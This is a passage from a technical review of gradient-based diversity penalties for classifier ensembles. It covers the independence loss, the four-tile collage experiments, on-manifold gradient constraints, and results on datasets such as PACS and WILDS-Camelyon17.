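The last test was to predict deaths in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic facts about the patients. With the full set of 1,053,490 patient visits, all methods had an AUC of about 0.75, and tuning selected the weakest independence loss available. With only 1,000 visits to train on, the independence loss reached an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.697 for negative correlation learning and 0.684 for networks that differed only in their random seeds. Ross and colleagues suggest that a small dataset allows a wider range of models, and that ordinary ensembles suffer because all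 their members settle on the same one. With 1,000 visits, two strongly independent networks did about as well as thirteen weakly independent ones.

They also showed the models to two intensive care clinicians. High blood levels of urea nitrogen and creatinine are both signs of kidney failure, but normally trained networks associated urea nitrogen with a higher risk of death and creatinine with a somewhat lower one, which confused the clinicians. In a pair trained with the independence loss, one network associated creatinine with a higher risk, as expected, and the other main features were roughly divided between the two. The normally trained networks had not shown that the two measurements carry much the same information. This is the paper's clearest case of networks dividing up redundant features in real data, but the evidence is a conversation with two people. It also involved tables with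 named columns, whereas single pixels don't have a meaning that a clinician could check in this way.

Training with the penalty took about one and a half times as long as training with new seeds alone, because the optimiser has to differentiate the gradients again. The method worked well with activation functions that keep rising in a straight line, such as ReLU, but gave inconsistent results with ones that level off, such as the sigmoid.

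### Different features without perpendicular gradients

The angle between two gradients depends on how the data is recorded. If the brightness model and the edge model from above received the second pixel in units ten times larger, their gradients would change from (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 10) and (1, −10). The independence loss would rise from 0 to 0.96, even though the models would still compute the same two things. Ross and colleagues recommend rescaling all the inputs to a common spread, which fixes this particular problem.

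Rescaling doesn't help when the recorded inputs mix the underlying features. Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Directions Orthogonal to a Classifier*, prove that two classifiers can use entirely separate hidden factors and still have gradients that aren't perpendicular. In their construction, the factors are independent given the label, and the data are an invertible function of them.

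Two models can rely on different hidden features and still be penalised. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1. Let $z_1$ be the brightness of an object and $z_2$ the brightness of its background, each equal to $y$ plus its own random noise with variance 1. Suppose the inputs are the contrast $x_1=z_1-z_2$ and the background $x_2=z_2$. The best score based on the object alone is $2z_1=2x_1+2x_2$, with gradient (2, 2). The best score based on the background alone is $2z_2=2x_2$, with gradient (0, 2). The independence loss for these two scores is 0.5, as high as for the outline model and the mixed model.

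Forcing the gradients to be perpendicular would do harm here. A model whose gradient is perpendicular to (2, 2) everywhere can depend only on $x_1-x_2$, which equals $z_1-2z_2$. It would use both hidden numbers and get at most 67% of the labels right, while a model that uses only the background gets 84%.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the penalised loss can favour a model that reuses part of what the first model uses over one that uses something new. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each equal the label plus independent noise, and let the data record $x_1=a-c$, $x_2=2a+b-2c$ and $x_3=c$. The first model uses $a+b$. Here are two candidates for the second:

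| Model | In recorded inputs | Gradient direction | Independence loss against the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: $a+b$ | $-x_1+x_2+x_3$ | (−1, 1, 1) | |
| Reuses $a$ | $x_1+x_3$ | (1, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Uses only $c$ | $x_3$ | (0, 0, 1) | 0.33 |

The two candidates are equally accurate, so the one that reuses $a$ has the lower total loss, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Xu and colleagues note that similar results hold for the unnormalised penalty that Teney and colleagues used in 2021.

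These constructions show that the penalty isn't guaranteed to work, but they don't show how often it fails on real pictures. It can't fail in this way when two features occupy separate parts of the picture, because no pixel then has a non-zero entry in both gradients and the dot product is zero. The bird and the sky meet at the bird's outline, though, so both models may well use the pixels along it.

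Xu and colleagues get the second model differently, by training a full classifier on everything in the data and dividing the first model's contribution out of its probabilities. With two equally common classes, if the full classifier gives odds of 36 to 1 for "bird" and the first model gives 9 to 1, the second model's odds are 4 to 1. This method involves no trade-off between diversity and accuracy, but the full classifier must use all the features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that simplicity bias can prevent that, and suggest gradient penalties as one remedy. The division also requires that neither classifier's probabilities reach zero. If the sky alone determines the label in the training data, both classifiers can be certain, and the division then can't recover the evidence from other features.

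Another weakness is that gradients describe only the effect of small changes to the input. Ross and colleagues called them "first-order explanations" in 2017, and a follow-up, *Right for Better Reasons*, argues that input gradients only approximate the decision boundary. How much this matters depends on how the model behaves between training images.

Suppose a model in the bird example adds $0.1x_1$ to a term that is −2 when the background value $x_2$ is low and 2 when it is high, with a steep rise halfway between. Both training pictures are far from the steep part, so the gradient at each is (0.1, 0). This is perpendicular to the background model's gradient of (0, 4), so the independence loss is zero. But for a bird away from the sky, at (1, 0), the new model's score is −1.9, and it makes the same mistake as the background model. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients makes this failure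 easier to produce, because a slope of 0.1 then counts as much as a slope of 4. Sigmoid units can produce functions that level off around the data and rise in the gaps, and Ross and colleagues suspected that this levelling off caused the inconsistent results with such units.

### Gradient diversity in image classifiers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) also uses gradient diversity, in this case to defend ensembles of image classifiers against adversarial examples. These are images with changes that are too small for people to notice but cause a classifier to give the wrong label. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier can train a substitute on the same data, craft the changes on the substitute and hope they also work on the target. The changes are more likely to fool several networks at once if the networks' losses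 rise in the same direction.

Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore penalised alignment between the gradients of the networks' losses. Their penalty is

$$\log\sum_{a<b}\exp\big(\cos(\nabla J_a,\nabla J_b)\big)$$

where $J_a$ is the loss of network $a$. This is a smooth stand-in for the largest cosine among all pairs. There is no square, so the ideal value for two networks is −1, where any small change that raises one network's loss lowers the other's. That is useful against an attacker, but it is a poor sign of different features, since two models with opposite gradients depend on the same pixels.

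They trained ensembles of five networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, the most successful of five attacks reduced a standard ensemble's accuracy to 8.6% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.03. The penalty raised this to 50.0%. When the changes could be three times as large, the penalty raised accuracy under the most successful attack only from 3.2% to 11.7%. The penalty doesn't require the networks to disagree about any training label, but it still lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.0% for ResNet-20 and from 85.1% to 82.4% for a plainer type of network. On MNIST, it fell by only 0.2 points.

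Kariyappa and Qureshi replaced ReLU with Leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero. ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so many entries in the gradients, and many terms in the dot products, were zero and provided no training signal.

*LOTOS* (2024), a later paper on robust ensembles, describes work from 2021 which argues that misaligned gradients aren't enough and that the gradients must also change slowly from one input to the next. A method that encouraged this outperformed the earlier ones. This fits the objection about locality, because a gradient that changes direction quickly is a poor guide to the classifier's behaviour even a small step away from the training picture.

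*Input-gradient space particle inference for neural network ensembles* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2023) uses input gradients to make the networks in an ensemble differ. The method treats the networks as "particles", samples from the range of weights that explain the data well. Each update pulls a network towards weights that fit the data and pushes it away from the other networks in proportion to how similar they are. Earlier methods of this kind measured similarity between weights or between predictions on the training data, and did not significantly improve on ordinary ensembles. Networks with different weights can still compute the same function, and the training labels leave little room for predictions to differ.

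Trinh and colleagues compare the gradients of the score for the correct label instead. They scale each gradient to length 1 and let the similarity fall off with the squared distance between them. In the simplest version, the similarity is $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert s-s'\rVert^2)$ for scaled gradients $s$ and $s'$. The three measures treat the same pairs of gradients differently:

| Gradients | Squared cosine | Cosine | Particle similarity |
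|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0.14 |

Only the squared cosine is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular. The repulsion between particles continues past that point, pushing their gradients towards opposite directions. In the full method, the repulsion is also stronger along directions in which the training images vary a lot, partly because two gradients can otherwise differ in directions in which natural images hardly vary.

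When the test images were corrupted, the method significantly outperformed ordinary ensembles and other ensemble methods on image classification and transfer learning tasks, in accuracy and in how well the networks' confidence matched their accuracy. Training took about three times as long. For ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, one pass through the data took 101 seconds instead of 31.

Trinh and colleagues distinguish their goal from that of the independence loss, whose first form dates from 2018. That loss was meant to find as many accurate models as possible that use distinct features, while Trinh and colleagues wanted an ensemble whose members compute different functions. They expect different gradients to encourage different features, but better accuracy on corrupted pictures could also come from networks that use the same feature in slightly different ways. Testing whether a gradient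 penalty makes an image classifier give up a simple feature for a complex one requires pictures in which the features are known and can be separated.

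## Image classifiers that use different parts of a picture

In 2021, Teney and colleagues built pictures that each contained four known features in separate places. They trained sets of classifiers on these pictures with a gradient penalty and measured which features each classifier used.

### The collages

Each picture is a collage of four tiles, each from a different dataset. The design extends the two-part pictures of Shah and colleagues, who joined handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles.

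| Tile | Content | Label 0 | Label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Zero | One |
| SVHN | Photographed house numbers | Zero | One |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small pictures of clothing | Pullover | Coat |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs of objects | Car | Truck |

In the 51,200 training collages, all four tiles match the label. Each of the four test sets has 10,240 collages. In each set, a different tile always matches the label, while the other three each show one of their two classes at random. A classifier that uses only the handwritten digit will get nearly everything right on the test set where the digit always matches the label, and about half right on the other three. The four scores therefore show, without heatmaps, which tiles a classifier relies on.

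Reviewers asked why the paper didn't use Colored MNIST, a popular test in which the colour of a digit predicts its label. Teney and colleagues answered that the colour only determines which input channel holds the digit's pixels, so the two features are already separate in the input. In the collages, all four tiles are greyscale and share one grid of pixels. To save computation, the team shrank each collage from 64 by 64 pixels to 16 by 16, which leaves 64 pixels per tile.

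### The training objective

The method divides a classifier into a backbone, which turns a picture $x$ into a list of features $h$, and a head, a small network that turns $h$ into class scores. All the models in the set share one backbone, and training leaves it unchanged. For photographs the backbone is a ResNet trained beforehand. For the collages there is no real backbone, because $h$ is just the pixels, and each head is a network with two hidden layers of 16 units. The heads $g_1,\dots,g_M$ all train at once to minimise

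$$\sum_{i}\text{prediction loss}(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i<j}\ \sum_{x}\nabla_h g_i^{*}(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j^{*}(h)$$

Here $g_i^{*}$ is the highest class score that head $i$ gives the picture. At each step, every head classifies the same small batch of pictures, and the program computes the gradient of each head's top score with respect to $h$. It then takes the dot product of the gradients for every pair of heads (496 pairs for 32 heads, 4,560 for 96), and the optimiser updates all the heads together. Using the gradient of the correct label's score or of the prediction loss gave worse results than using the gradient of the top score.

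One reviewer suggested comparing the heads' internal activations instead. Teney and colleagues objected that reordering the units inside a network would make its activations look different without changing what it computes. The network's gradient with respect to the input would also stay the same.

The penalty closely resembles the independence loss of Ross and colleagues, which the paper's authors noticed only after writing it, according to the supplement. The new penalty omits the square and the division by the gradients' lengths, so heads can also lower it by becoming less sensitive to their input. For example, the gradients (4, 0) and (2, 2) have a dot product of 8. Halving both gradients reduces the dot product to 2 but leaves their squared cosine at 0.5. The penalty therefore rewards smoother models as well as different ones, which matters for the results on photographs below.

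Without the square, opposite gradients also give a negative penalty. This is probably not why the method works, because variants that used only the absolute values or the positive parts of the gradients can't produce negative penalties and performed about as well. Teney and colleagues also tried more elaborate measures, including the cosine and a smooth approximation of the largest dot product among all pairs, but none was better than the plain dot product.

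### Results on the collages

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best model on each test set. The last row comes from networks trained on collages in which only one tile predicted the label, so it shows roughly how much a network of this type can learn from each tile.

| | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models, different seeds only | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
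| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Trained on one informative tile | 99.7 | 89.8 | 77.3 | 68.4 |

Training with the penalty produced a useful model for every tile, whereas changing just the random seed produced one only for the digit. The best models achieved about 80% of the possible improvement over guessing on the house numbers, 70% on the clothes and 60% on the vehicles. Training 96 models instead of 32 raised the accuracies only slightly.

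The models also specialised in more detailed results from Teney and colleagues. The best model for house numbers scored 79.3% on that test set and between 51% and 52.2% on the other three. The best model for vehicles specialised less. It scored 59.6% on its own test set and 56.1% on the clothing one, so it probably used a little of both tiles.

Making the models smoother doesn't explain these results. When Teney and colleagues used the collages again in 2022, they also tried penalties that only shrink each model's own gradients. Sets of eight models trained this way averaged at most 63.8% over the four test sets, compared with 62.5% for standard training. Hiding random pixels from each model during training brought the average to 64.1%.

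The specialised models are not equally accurate. A model that uses only the vehicle tile would classify about 61% of ordinary collages correctly, compared with more than 95% for a model that uses only the digit. Each tile predicts the label perfectly in principle, but a tiny network working from 64 grey pixels can't classify them all equally well. The models therefore don't all fit into a narrow Rashomon set, and the penalty has to be strong enough to push some of them to a much higher prediction loss.

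Teney and colleagues described their method as the first to evade the simplicity bias. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), which appeared three months earlier, also has a claim to be first. It used adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to mislead it as much as possible within a set limit. Shah and colleagues had tried this on their two-part pictures without success. *Better Safe Than Sorry* allowed alterations large enough to make the digit unreliable but none to the vehicle, and the resulting networks did not rely on the digit. Setting such limits requires knowing which half is misleading, as did the expert's mask in the earlier work of Ross and colleagues. Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty doesn't require that knowledge during training, though choosing among the finished models does.

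### Whether a diverse set must contain complex models

Training models to differ from one another should be enough to find complex ones, even though the training objective doesn't include complexity. The argument is that, because of the simplicity bias, standard training always finds a model among the simplest that fit the data. Any model that fits the data but differs from that one must then be more complex.

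The weak point is that many different models can be equally simple. Shah and colleagues define a feature as maximally simple if a model can use it with a single threshold. In MNIST, a one usually has ink in the middle and a zero usually doesn't, so a threshold on one central pixel separates many of the ones from the zeros. A threshold on a neighbouring pixel gives an equally simple model whose gradient is perpendicular to that of the first. The artificial dataset in which Shah and colleagues made all 50 features equally simple would allow 50 different models that are equally simple.

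Something like this happened on the collages when Teney and colleagues trained the models one after another, which was their first design. Each new model used another pixel of the handwritten digit, and none moved to a different tile. This continued even after they had trained a very large number of models, and even when the penalty compared each new model with all the previous ones. They intended training all the models in parallel as a baseline and were surprised that it worked better. They also report that the people who developed the find-another-explanation procedure, which trains models in sequence, told them privately that sequential training fails in most cases.

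A weaker version of the argument still holds if we assume that all the gradients must be perpendicular. The digit tile has 64 pixels, so at most 64 perpendicular gradients can lie entirely within it, and a 65th model would have to use another tile. The true limit is lower because pixels near the edge of the tile are nearly always black and carry little information about the label. By this reasoning, a set has to use up the simple features before any model is forced to use complex ones, which helps explain why the method needs so many models.

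The argument about simple and complex ends doesn't explain why only parallel training moved models off the digit tile, since the count is the same whether models train in sequence or in parallel. Their explanation is that sequential training makes each model only marginally different from the last, whereas parallel training applies the constraints between all pairs at once. That seems plausible, but it concerns how the optimiser behaves, which the argument leaves out.

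The number of models needed also depends on details that neither version of the argument covers. In the 2022 experiments, eight models trained with the 2021 penalty averaged 64.2% over the four test sets, and 128 models averaged 79.2%. Teney and colleagues wrote that a penalty on gradients alone requires far more than 32 models before any of them uses a tile other than the digit. In 2021, 32 had been enough. The later experiments shrank the collages with a smoother method, adjusted their contrast and used a smaller network, and any of these changes could explain the difference. The form of the penalty also mattered. With the squared cosine, 1,024 models averaged 71.9%, less than the 128 models with the dot product.

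Another assumption is that standard training always favors simple features. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* argues that this preference changes with the amount of training data. It assumes that a network behaves like a good compression program, minimizing the combined length of a rule and a list of the labels the rule gets wrong. For a hundred pictures, a simple rule that is right 95% of the time gives the shorter total, because there are only about five exceptions to list. With a million pictures the list grows to about 50,000 exceptions, and a more complex rule that has none becomes shorter overall. Experiments on a variant of Colored MNIST agreed with this account. If it is right, standard training on a large dataset may already find a complex feature, and pushing models away from that feature could lead to simpler ones. This matters less for the collages, where the simplest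 tile is also the one a small network classifies most accurately.

So the argument gives good reason to expect complex models in a diverse set, but doesn't guarantee them. In their answers to reviewers, Teney and colleagues make the more modest claim that the method improves the sampling of possible models, whether or not simplicity bias is why standard training favours one of them.

### Actions in photographs

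Biased Activity Recognition is a dataset of photographs of people doing six activities: climbing, diving, fishing, racing, throwing and vaulting. The settings differ between the training and test pictures. For example, the climbers are on rock in training and on ice in testing. A classifier that has learned to recognise climbing by the rock face will therefore do badly on the test pictures of climbers.

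The backbone was a ResNet-50 with frozen weights, and each head had two hidden layers of 512 units. The best model's accuracy on the test photographs rose from 64.9% with standard training to 67.1% with the penalty.

Teney and colleagues also tried simpler penalties that don't compare models. One kind penalises the length of a model's gradient to make the model smoother, so that its scores change less when the features change. Another penalises large logits, the raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. These penalties reached 67.0% accuracy, a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 2.2 for the diversity penalty. The 0.1-point difference is too small to be evidence that diversity helped. Diversity may still have contributed, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. But the diversity penalty also shortens gradients, so smoother models are the simpler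 explanation for most of its gain.

Teney and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty on the test photographs, and found no reliable way to choose it without them. The comparison between the penalties is fair in this respect, but all of the improved figures are probably higher than someone without such photographs could expect.

### From photographs to paintings

PACS contains pictures of the same kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. A classifier is trained on three styles and tested on the fourth, which gives four separate results, one for each test style. For each test style, Teney and colleagues trained a complete ResNet-18 on the other three in the standard way, then froze its features and trained the heads on top.

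The best model's accuracy, averaged over the four choices, rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. A plot of the gradients of 64 models, with paintings as the test style, shows that they are more spread out with the penalty than without it, so the penalty did make the models differ. The plot can't show how much of the 1.3-point gain came from those differences, because the penalty can also improve a model by smoothing it, as it may have done on the activity photographs.

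The method may also have been partly fitted to this dataset. Teney and colleagues say they did most of their development on the collages and on PACS with paintings as the test style, which they picked because other methods' results suggested that an improvement would be easiest to see there. They also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training the backbone. This helped the baseline too, and the baseline was noticeably stronger than those in other papers, so the gain isn't just the result of a weak comparison.

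On the collages, the penalty compared gradients pixel by pixel, but on both real datasets it compared gradients with respect to a ResNet's channels, each averaged over the whole picture. Each channel responds to some pattern, and its average shows how strongly the pattern is present but not where. Two heads can therefore have perpendicular gradients while both depend on the same region, if they use different channels that respond to it. For this reason, only the collage experiments directly show models using different parts of a picture.

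For the real datasets, Teney and colleagues also multiplied each entry of the gradient by the feature itself before taking the dot product, which worked clearly better than using the gradient alone. If a channel's value is zero for a picture, its entry in the product is also zero, so two heads that are both sensitive to fur are not penalized for it on a picture without fur.

### The limits of the method

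The method needs dozens of models, most of which will be of no use. Because the heads are small and share each batch of pictures, a laptop's graphics card could easily train 96 of them. Training 96 complete ResNets would take far more computing power. When a reviewer asked about this, Teney and colleagues replied that extending the method to complete networks requires no new idea, but that they had lacked the computing power to try it.

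Sharing a frozen backbone saves that computation, but no head can use a feature that the backbone did not learn in standard training. Teney and colleagues explained in 2022 that training the backbone along with the heads would not solve this, because the backbone could copy one feature into several channels and each head could use a different copy. The heads' gradients would then be perpendicular even though every head relied on the same feature.

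Even a large set may not contain a useful model. Another reviewer asked whether each model might use a mixture of spurious and reliable features. Teney and colleagues agreed that they could not promise a meaningful separation. They do claim, based on work by Ross and colleagues, that models in a large enough set can't be broken down further into simpler functions that are locally independent of each other. This does not guarantee that a person would recognise the features each model uses.

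If the set has too few models, one of them may rely on both the bird's outline and the sky behind it, and choosing among the models can't then separate the two features. If it has too many, the outline may be divided among them so finely that none recognises birds well. The right number of models depends on the task and can't be determined from the training data.

In 2022, Teney and colleagues mapped the input gradients of models trained on the collages with only the independence loss, and found that each model relied on one pixel or a few. The loss treats a change to one isolated pixel like any other change to the picture, although photographs hardly ever differ in that way.

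## Restricting the differences to natural image variation

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have almost the same value. Two classifiers that each use only one of two neighbouring pixels have perpendicular input gradients, so their independence loss is zero, but they give nearly every photograph the same label. In 2022, Teney and colleagues added a second penalty, which pushes each model's gradient towards changes that occur in natural images.

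### Perpendicular gradients with identical predictions

Suppose that pictures have three pixels and the third is always black, so $x_3=0$ and all the data lie in a plane. (The corner pixels of MNIST digits are nearly always black.) One model's score is $x_1+x_3$ and another's is $x_1-x_3$. Their gradients, (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so the independence loss is at its minimum even though both scores equal $x_1$ on every picture. The models differ only in how they respond to changes in the third pixel, which never occur in the data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows the same problem with data along a line, which two perpendicular decision boundaries cross at the same point.

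Natural images occupy only a small, low-dimensional part of the space of all pixel arrays, the data manifold. The directions in which a picture can change slightly and still look natural make up the tangent space at that picture. In the example, the manifold is the plane, and the tangent space contains every direction whose third entry is zero. The on-manifold loss measures how far a gradient is from its projection, the nearest vector in the tangent space:

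$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}}(f,x)=\big\lVert\,\text{proj}(x,\nabla f(x))-\nabla f(x)\,\big\rVert^2$$

The projection of (1, 0, 1) is (1, 0, 0). The difference is (0, 0, −1), so the loss is 1, and it is also 1 for (1, 0, −1). The two penalties together treat three pairs of models as follows:

| Gradients | Independence loss | On-manifold loss of each model | Predictions on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
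| (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) | 0 | 1 | Identical |
| (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | Identical |
| (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | Can differ |

Removing the third entry from a gradient doesn't change any score on the data, so a model can satisfy the on-manifold constraint without losing accuracy. Teney and colleagues report that the constraint typically had no effect on in-domain performance. But once both models' gradients lose their third entry, they are identical and the independence loss is 1. To bring both penalties to zero, one model has to use $x_2$, which doesn't reduce accuracy if $x_2$ also predicts the label.

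For $M$ models, training minimises the sum over the training pictures of

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(f_m)+\frac{\lambda_{\text{indep}}}{M^2}\sum_{m,m'}\cos^2(\nabla f_m,\nabla f_{m'})+\frac{\lambda_{\text{manifold}}}{M}\sum_{m}\mathcal{L}_{\text{manifold}}(f_m)$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second is the independence loss of Ross and colleagues. Its sum includes each model paired with itself, but the cosine for these pairs is always 1, so they only add a constant. The coefficients $\lambda_{\text{indep}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{manifold}}$ weight the penalties. Unlike the cosine, the on-manifold loss depends on the gradient's length, so halving the gradient (1, 0, 1) reduces its loss from 1 to 0.25.

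### Projecting a gradient onto the manifold

The manifold of natural images has no formula, so it has to be estimated from pictures, which don't need labels. Teney and colleagues tried two estimates.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of pictures varies most. For the collages, the team kept the top 24, which account for about 85% of the variance. The program projects a gradient by taking its dot product with each direction, multiplying the direction by the result and adding up the products. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the only direction of variation is (1, 1), scaled to length 1. The gradient (1, 0) of a model that uses only the first pixel then has the projection (0.5, 0.5) and an on-manifold loss of 0.5. A model that responds equally to both pixels has a loss of zero.

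PCA gives the same directions for every picture, as if the manifold were flat, but the natural directions vary from one real picture to another. For example, moving a handwritten digit slightly to the right changes different pixels for a zero than for a one.

A variational auto-encoder (VAE) can follow such differences. It is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, 24 in the case of the collages, and then reconstructs the picture from the list. After training on the unlabelled pictures, it reproduces changes of the kind found in them and tends to lose other changes. To find out how much of a gradient survives, the program sends the picture $x$ and the gradient $v$ through the layers side by side:

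| Layer | What happens to the picture | What happens to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x$ becomes $Wx+b$ | $v$ becomes $Wv$ |
| ReLU | Entries of $x$ below zero become zero | The same entries of $v$ become zero |
| Sigmoid $\sigma$ | $x$ becomes $\sigma(x)$ | $v$ becomes $v\,\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$ |

Each operation in the last column is the derivative of the one beside it. The result is the change in the reconstruction per unit of distance when the picture moves a tiny step along $v$.

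An auto-encoder for the two equal pixels could compute $h=\text{ReLU}(0.5x_1+0.5x_2)$ and return $(h,h)$. It reconstructs the picture (1, 1) exactly. The gradient (1, 0) becomes 0.5 in the first layer, passes through the ReLU unchanged because the ReLU's input for this picture is positive, and comes out as (0.5, 0.5), the same result as with PCA. In a larger auto-encoder, different pictures activate different ReLU units, so the projection depends on the picture.

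The choice of unlabelled pictures also matters, because the constraint can't help to separate two properties that never vary separately in them. In the bird example, the only training pictures are (1, 1) and (0, 0), which lie on a line, like the equal pixels. A projection fitted to these alone would turn the outline model's gradient (4, 0) into (2, 2), for an on-manifold loss of 8. The background model would have the same loss, and the mixed model, whose gradient is already (2, 2), would have none. Adding unlabelled pictures of birds away from the sky, at (1, 0), spreads the data over the whole plane, and all three models then have a loss of zero.

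Teney and colleagues recommend using pictures that include the kind expected at test time. For the collages, they fitted both estimates to the training and test pictures together, without labels, so that every combination of tiles was present. The methods they compared against did not have this information.

Ross and colleagues had earlier proposed a stricter version that projects the gradients before applying the independence loss. This hard projection turns both (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) into (1, 0, 0), so their independence loss is 1 instead of 0. In early experiments by Teney and colleagues, the hard projection failed for networks with hidden layers because the independence loss became too difficult to optimise. The soft penalty was easier to train and worked better with an imperfect estimate of the manifold. But it allows compromises between the two losses, such as the gradients (1, 0,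 0.5) and (1, 0, −0.5), which have an independence loss of 0.36 and an on-manifold loss of 0.25 each. The weights on the two losses determine whether this pair has a lower total loss than a pair that uses another feature.

### How many models a dataset allows

A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which an image can change while staying on the manifold. A tangent space of 24 dimensions can contain at most 24 mutually perpendicular gradients, so the intrinsic dimension limits how many models can satisfy both constraints exactly.

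Teney and colleagues estimated the data's intrinsic dimension from the distances between nearest neighbours. Doubling the search radius around a point should double the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, quadruple it if they lie on a sheet, and multiply it by $2^k$ in $k$ dimensions. For the collages, the estimate was 23.8, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over ten runs.

Sets of 4 to 24 models gave excellent results, with larger sets learning finer features, and accuracy fell beyond 24 models. Teney and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with the theory. But they had given both the PCA and the auto-encoder 24 dimensions, so neither could pass more than 24 independent directions at any one picture, whatever the true dimension of the data. Some of the agreement may therefore come from this choice. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that one can still train more models than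 the manifold has dimensions, and that doing so can add diversity, but the models' gradients can't all be exactly perpendicular.

Most tasks should allow fewer models than the intrinsic dimension, because not every natural change helps to predict the label. Teney and colleagues define a dataset's degree of underspecification, for a given class of models $\mathcal{H}$, as a ratio of volumes:

$$\frac{\text{vol}(\mathcal{H}')}{\text{vol}(\mathcal{H})}$$

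$\mathcal{H}'$ is the largest subset of $\mathcal{H}$ in which every model has a training loss below one small constant and a validation loss below another, and any two models give different answers on almost every out-of-distribution image. The definition only counts images on the manifold of natural images. Without that restriction, nearly every model would be severely underspecified, since models can differ in endless ways on arrays of pixels that no camera would produce.

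Taken literally, the last condition is too strict for a task with two labels. At least two of any three models must assign the same label to a given picture, so three or more models cannot all disagree with each other on almost every picture. Even four perfect models, one for each collage tile, would fail the condition, because any two of them would disagree on only half of the collages with randomly chosen tiles. The definition therefore describes the idea but is hard to use as a measurement.

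Teney and colleagues suggest counting how many models reach a normal prediction loss under both constraints. Some of their models converged while the loss of others stayed high, but they left a proper test of this measure to future work.

### Results on the collages

The 2022 experiments used the four-tile collages described earlier and very small networks, with one hidden layer of eight units. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the best model on each test set, with sets of eight models unless stated otherwise. These accuracies are from before the masked fine-tuning that the full method adds.

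| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| Independence loss (squared cosine) | 99.7 | 50.4 | 51.5 | 50.2 | 63.0 |
| Independence loss (dot product) | 99.5 | 53.5 | 53.3 | 50.5 | 64.2 |
| Both constraints, PCA | 97.3 | 69.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 72.3 |
| Both constraints, VAE | 96.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 | 62.1 | 76.2 |
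| Dot product only, 128 models | 98.7 | 84.9 | 71.6 | 61.5 | 79.2 |
| Trained on data from each test condition | 99.9 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 68.6 | 85.5 |

With eight models, the independence loss alone barely improved on standard training. Adding the on-manifold constraint produced a useful model for every tile, and the auto-encoder did better than PCA, almost entirely because of the house-number tile (SVHN). The dot product alone did better still with 128 models, mainly on the clothing tile. So at this stage, the constraint greatly reduced the number of models needed but did not give the highest accuracy.

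With both constraints, the models' gradients covered regions of the picture instead of isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues found this remarkable because the networks had no convolutions, the layers that most image classifiers use to process neighbouring pixels together. The regions probably come from the manifold estimate, which was fitted to thousands of collages in which the pixels within a tile changed together, often separately from the other tiles.

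The team repeated the experiment with a frozen ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, which turned each full-size collage into 128 channels on an eight-by-eight grid. They applied both penalties to this output instead of to the pixels. Standard training averaged 62.6% over the four test sets, and one set of classifiers trained with both penalties averaged 85.8%, compared with 95.1% for training on data from each test condition. In these runs the dot product worked better than the cosine, and the team says it doesn't know why.

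### Tumour images from new hospitals

WILDS-Camelyon17 is a dataset of microscope images of tissue, each labelled "tumour" or "normal". The training, validation and test images come from different hospitals. The dataset's creators trained ten copies of the DenseNet-121 network from different random seeds, and the copies varied widely in accuracy on images from hospitals not used in training.

Teney and colleagues took the 1,024 features in the last layer of one of these networks, kept them frozen and trained sets of 12 linear classifiers on them. The gradient of a linear classifier is simply its list of weights, which is the same for every picture. This makes the penalties cheap to compute, and it may also be why hard projection worked here. The average accuracy of the best classifier at the test hospitals was as follows:

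| Training | Accuracy at the test hospitals (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.4 |
| Independence loss | 74.6 |
| Soft penalty, VAE | 80.3 |
| Hard projection, VAE | 76.3 |
| Soft penalty, PCA | 79.0 |
| Hard projection, PCA | 81.6 |

The gain of 13.2 points for hard projection with PCA is the largest that this version achieved on any of the ten pretrained networks. Here are its gains on all ten:

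| Pretrained network | Standard training (%) | Gain from independence loss | Gain from hard projection, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (used above) | 68.4 | +6.2 | +13.2 |
| 2 | 78.0 | +4.5 | +5.8 |
| 3 | 73.3 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 4 | 60.4 | +4.4 | +12.2 |
| 5 | 78.3 | −1.5 | +0.1 |
| 6 | 78.5 | +2.9 | +5.3 |
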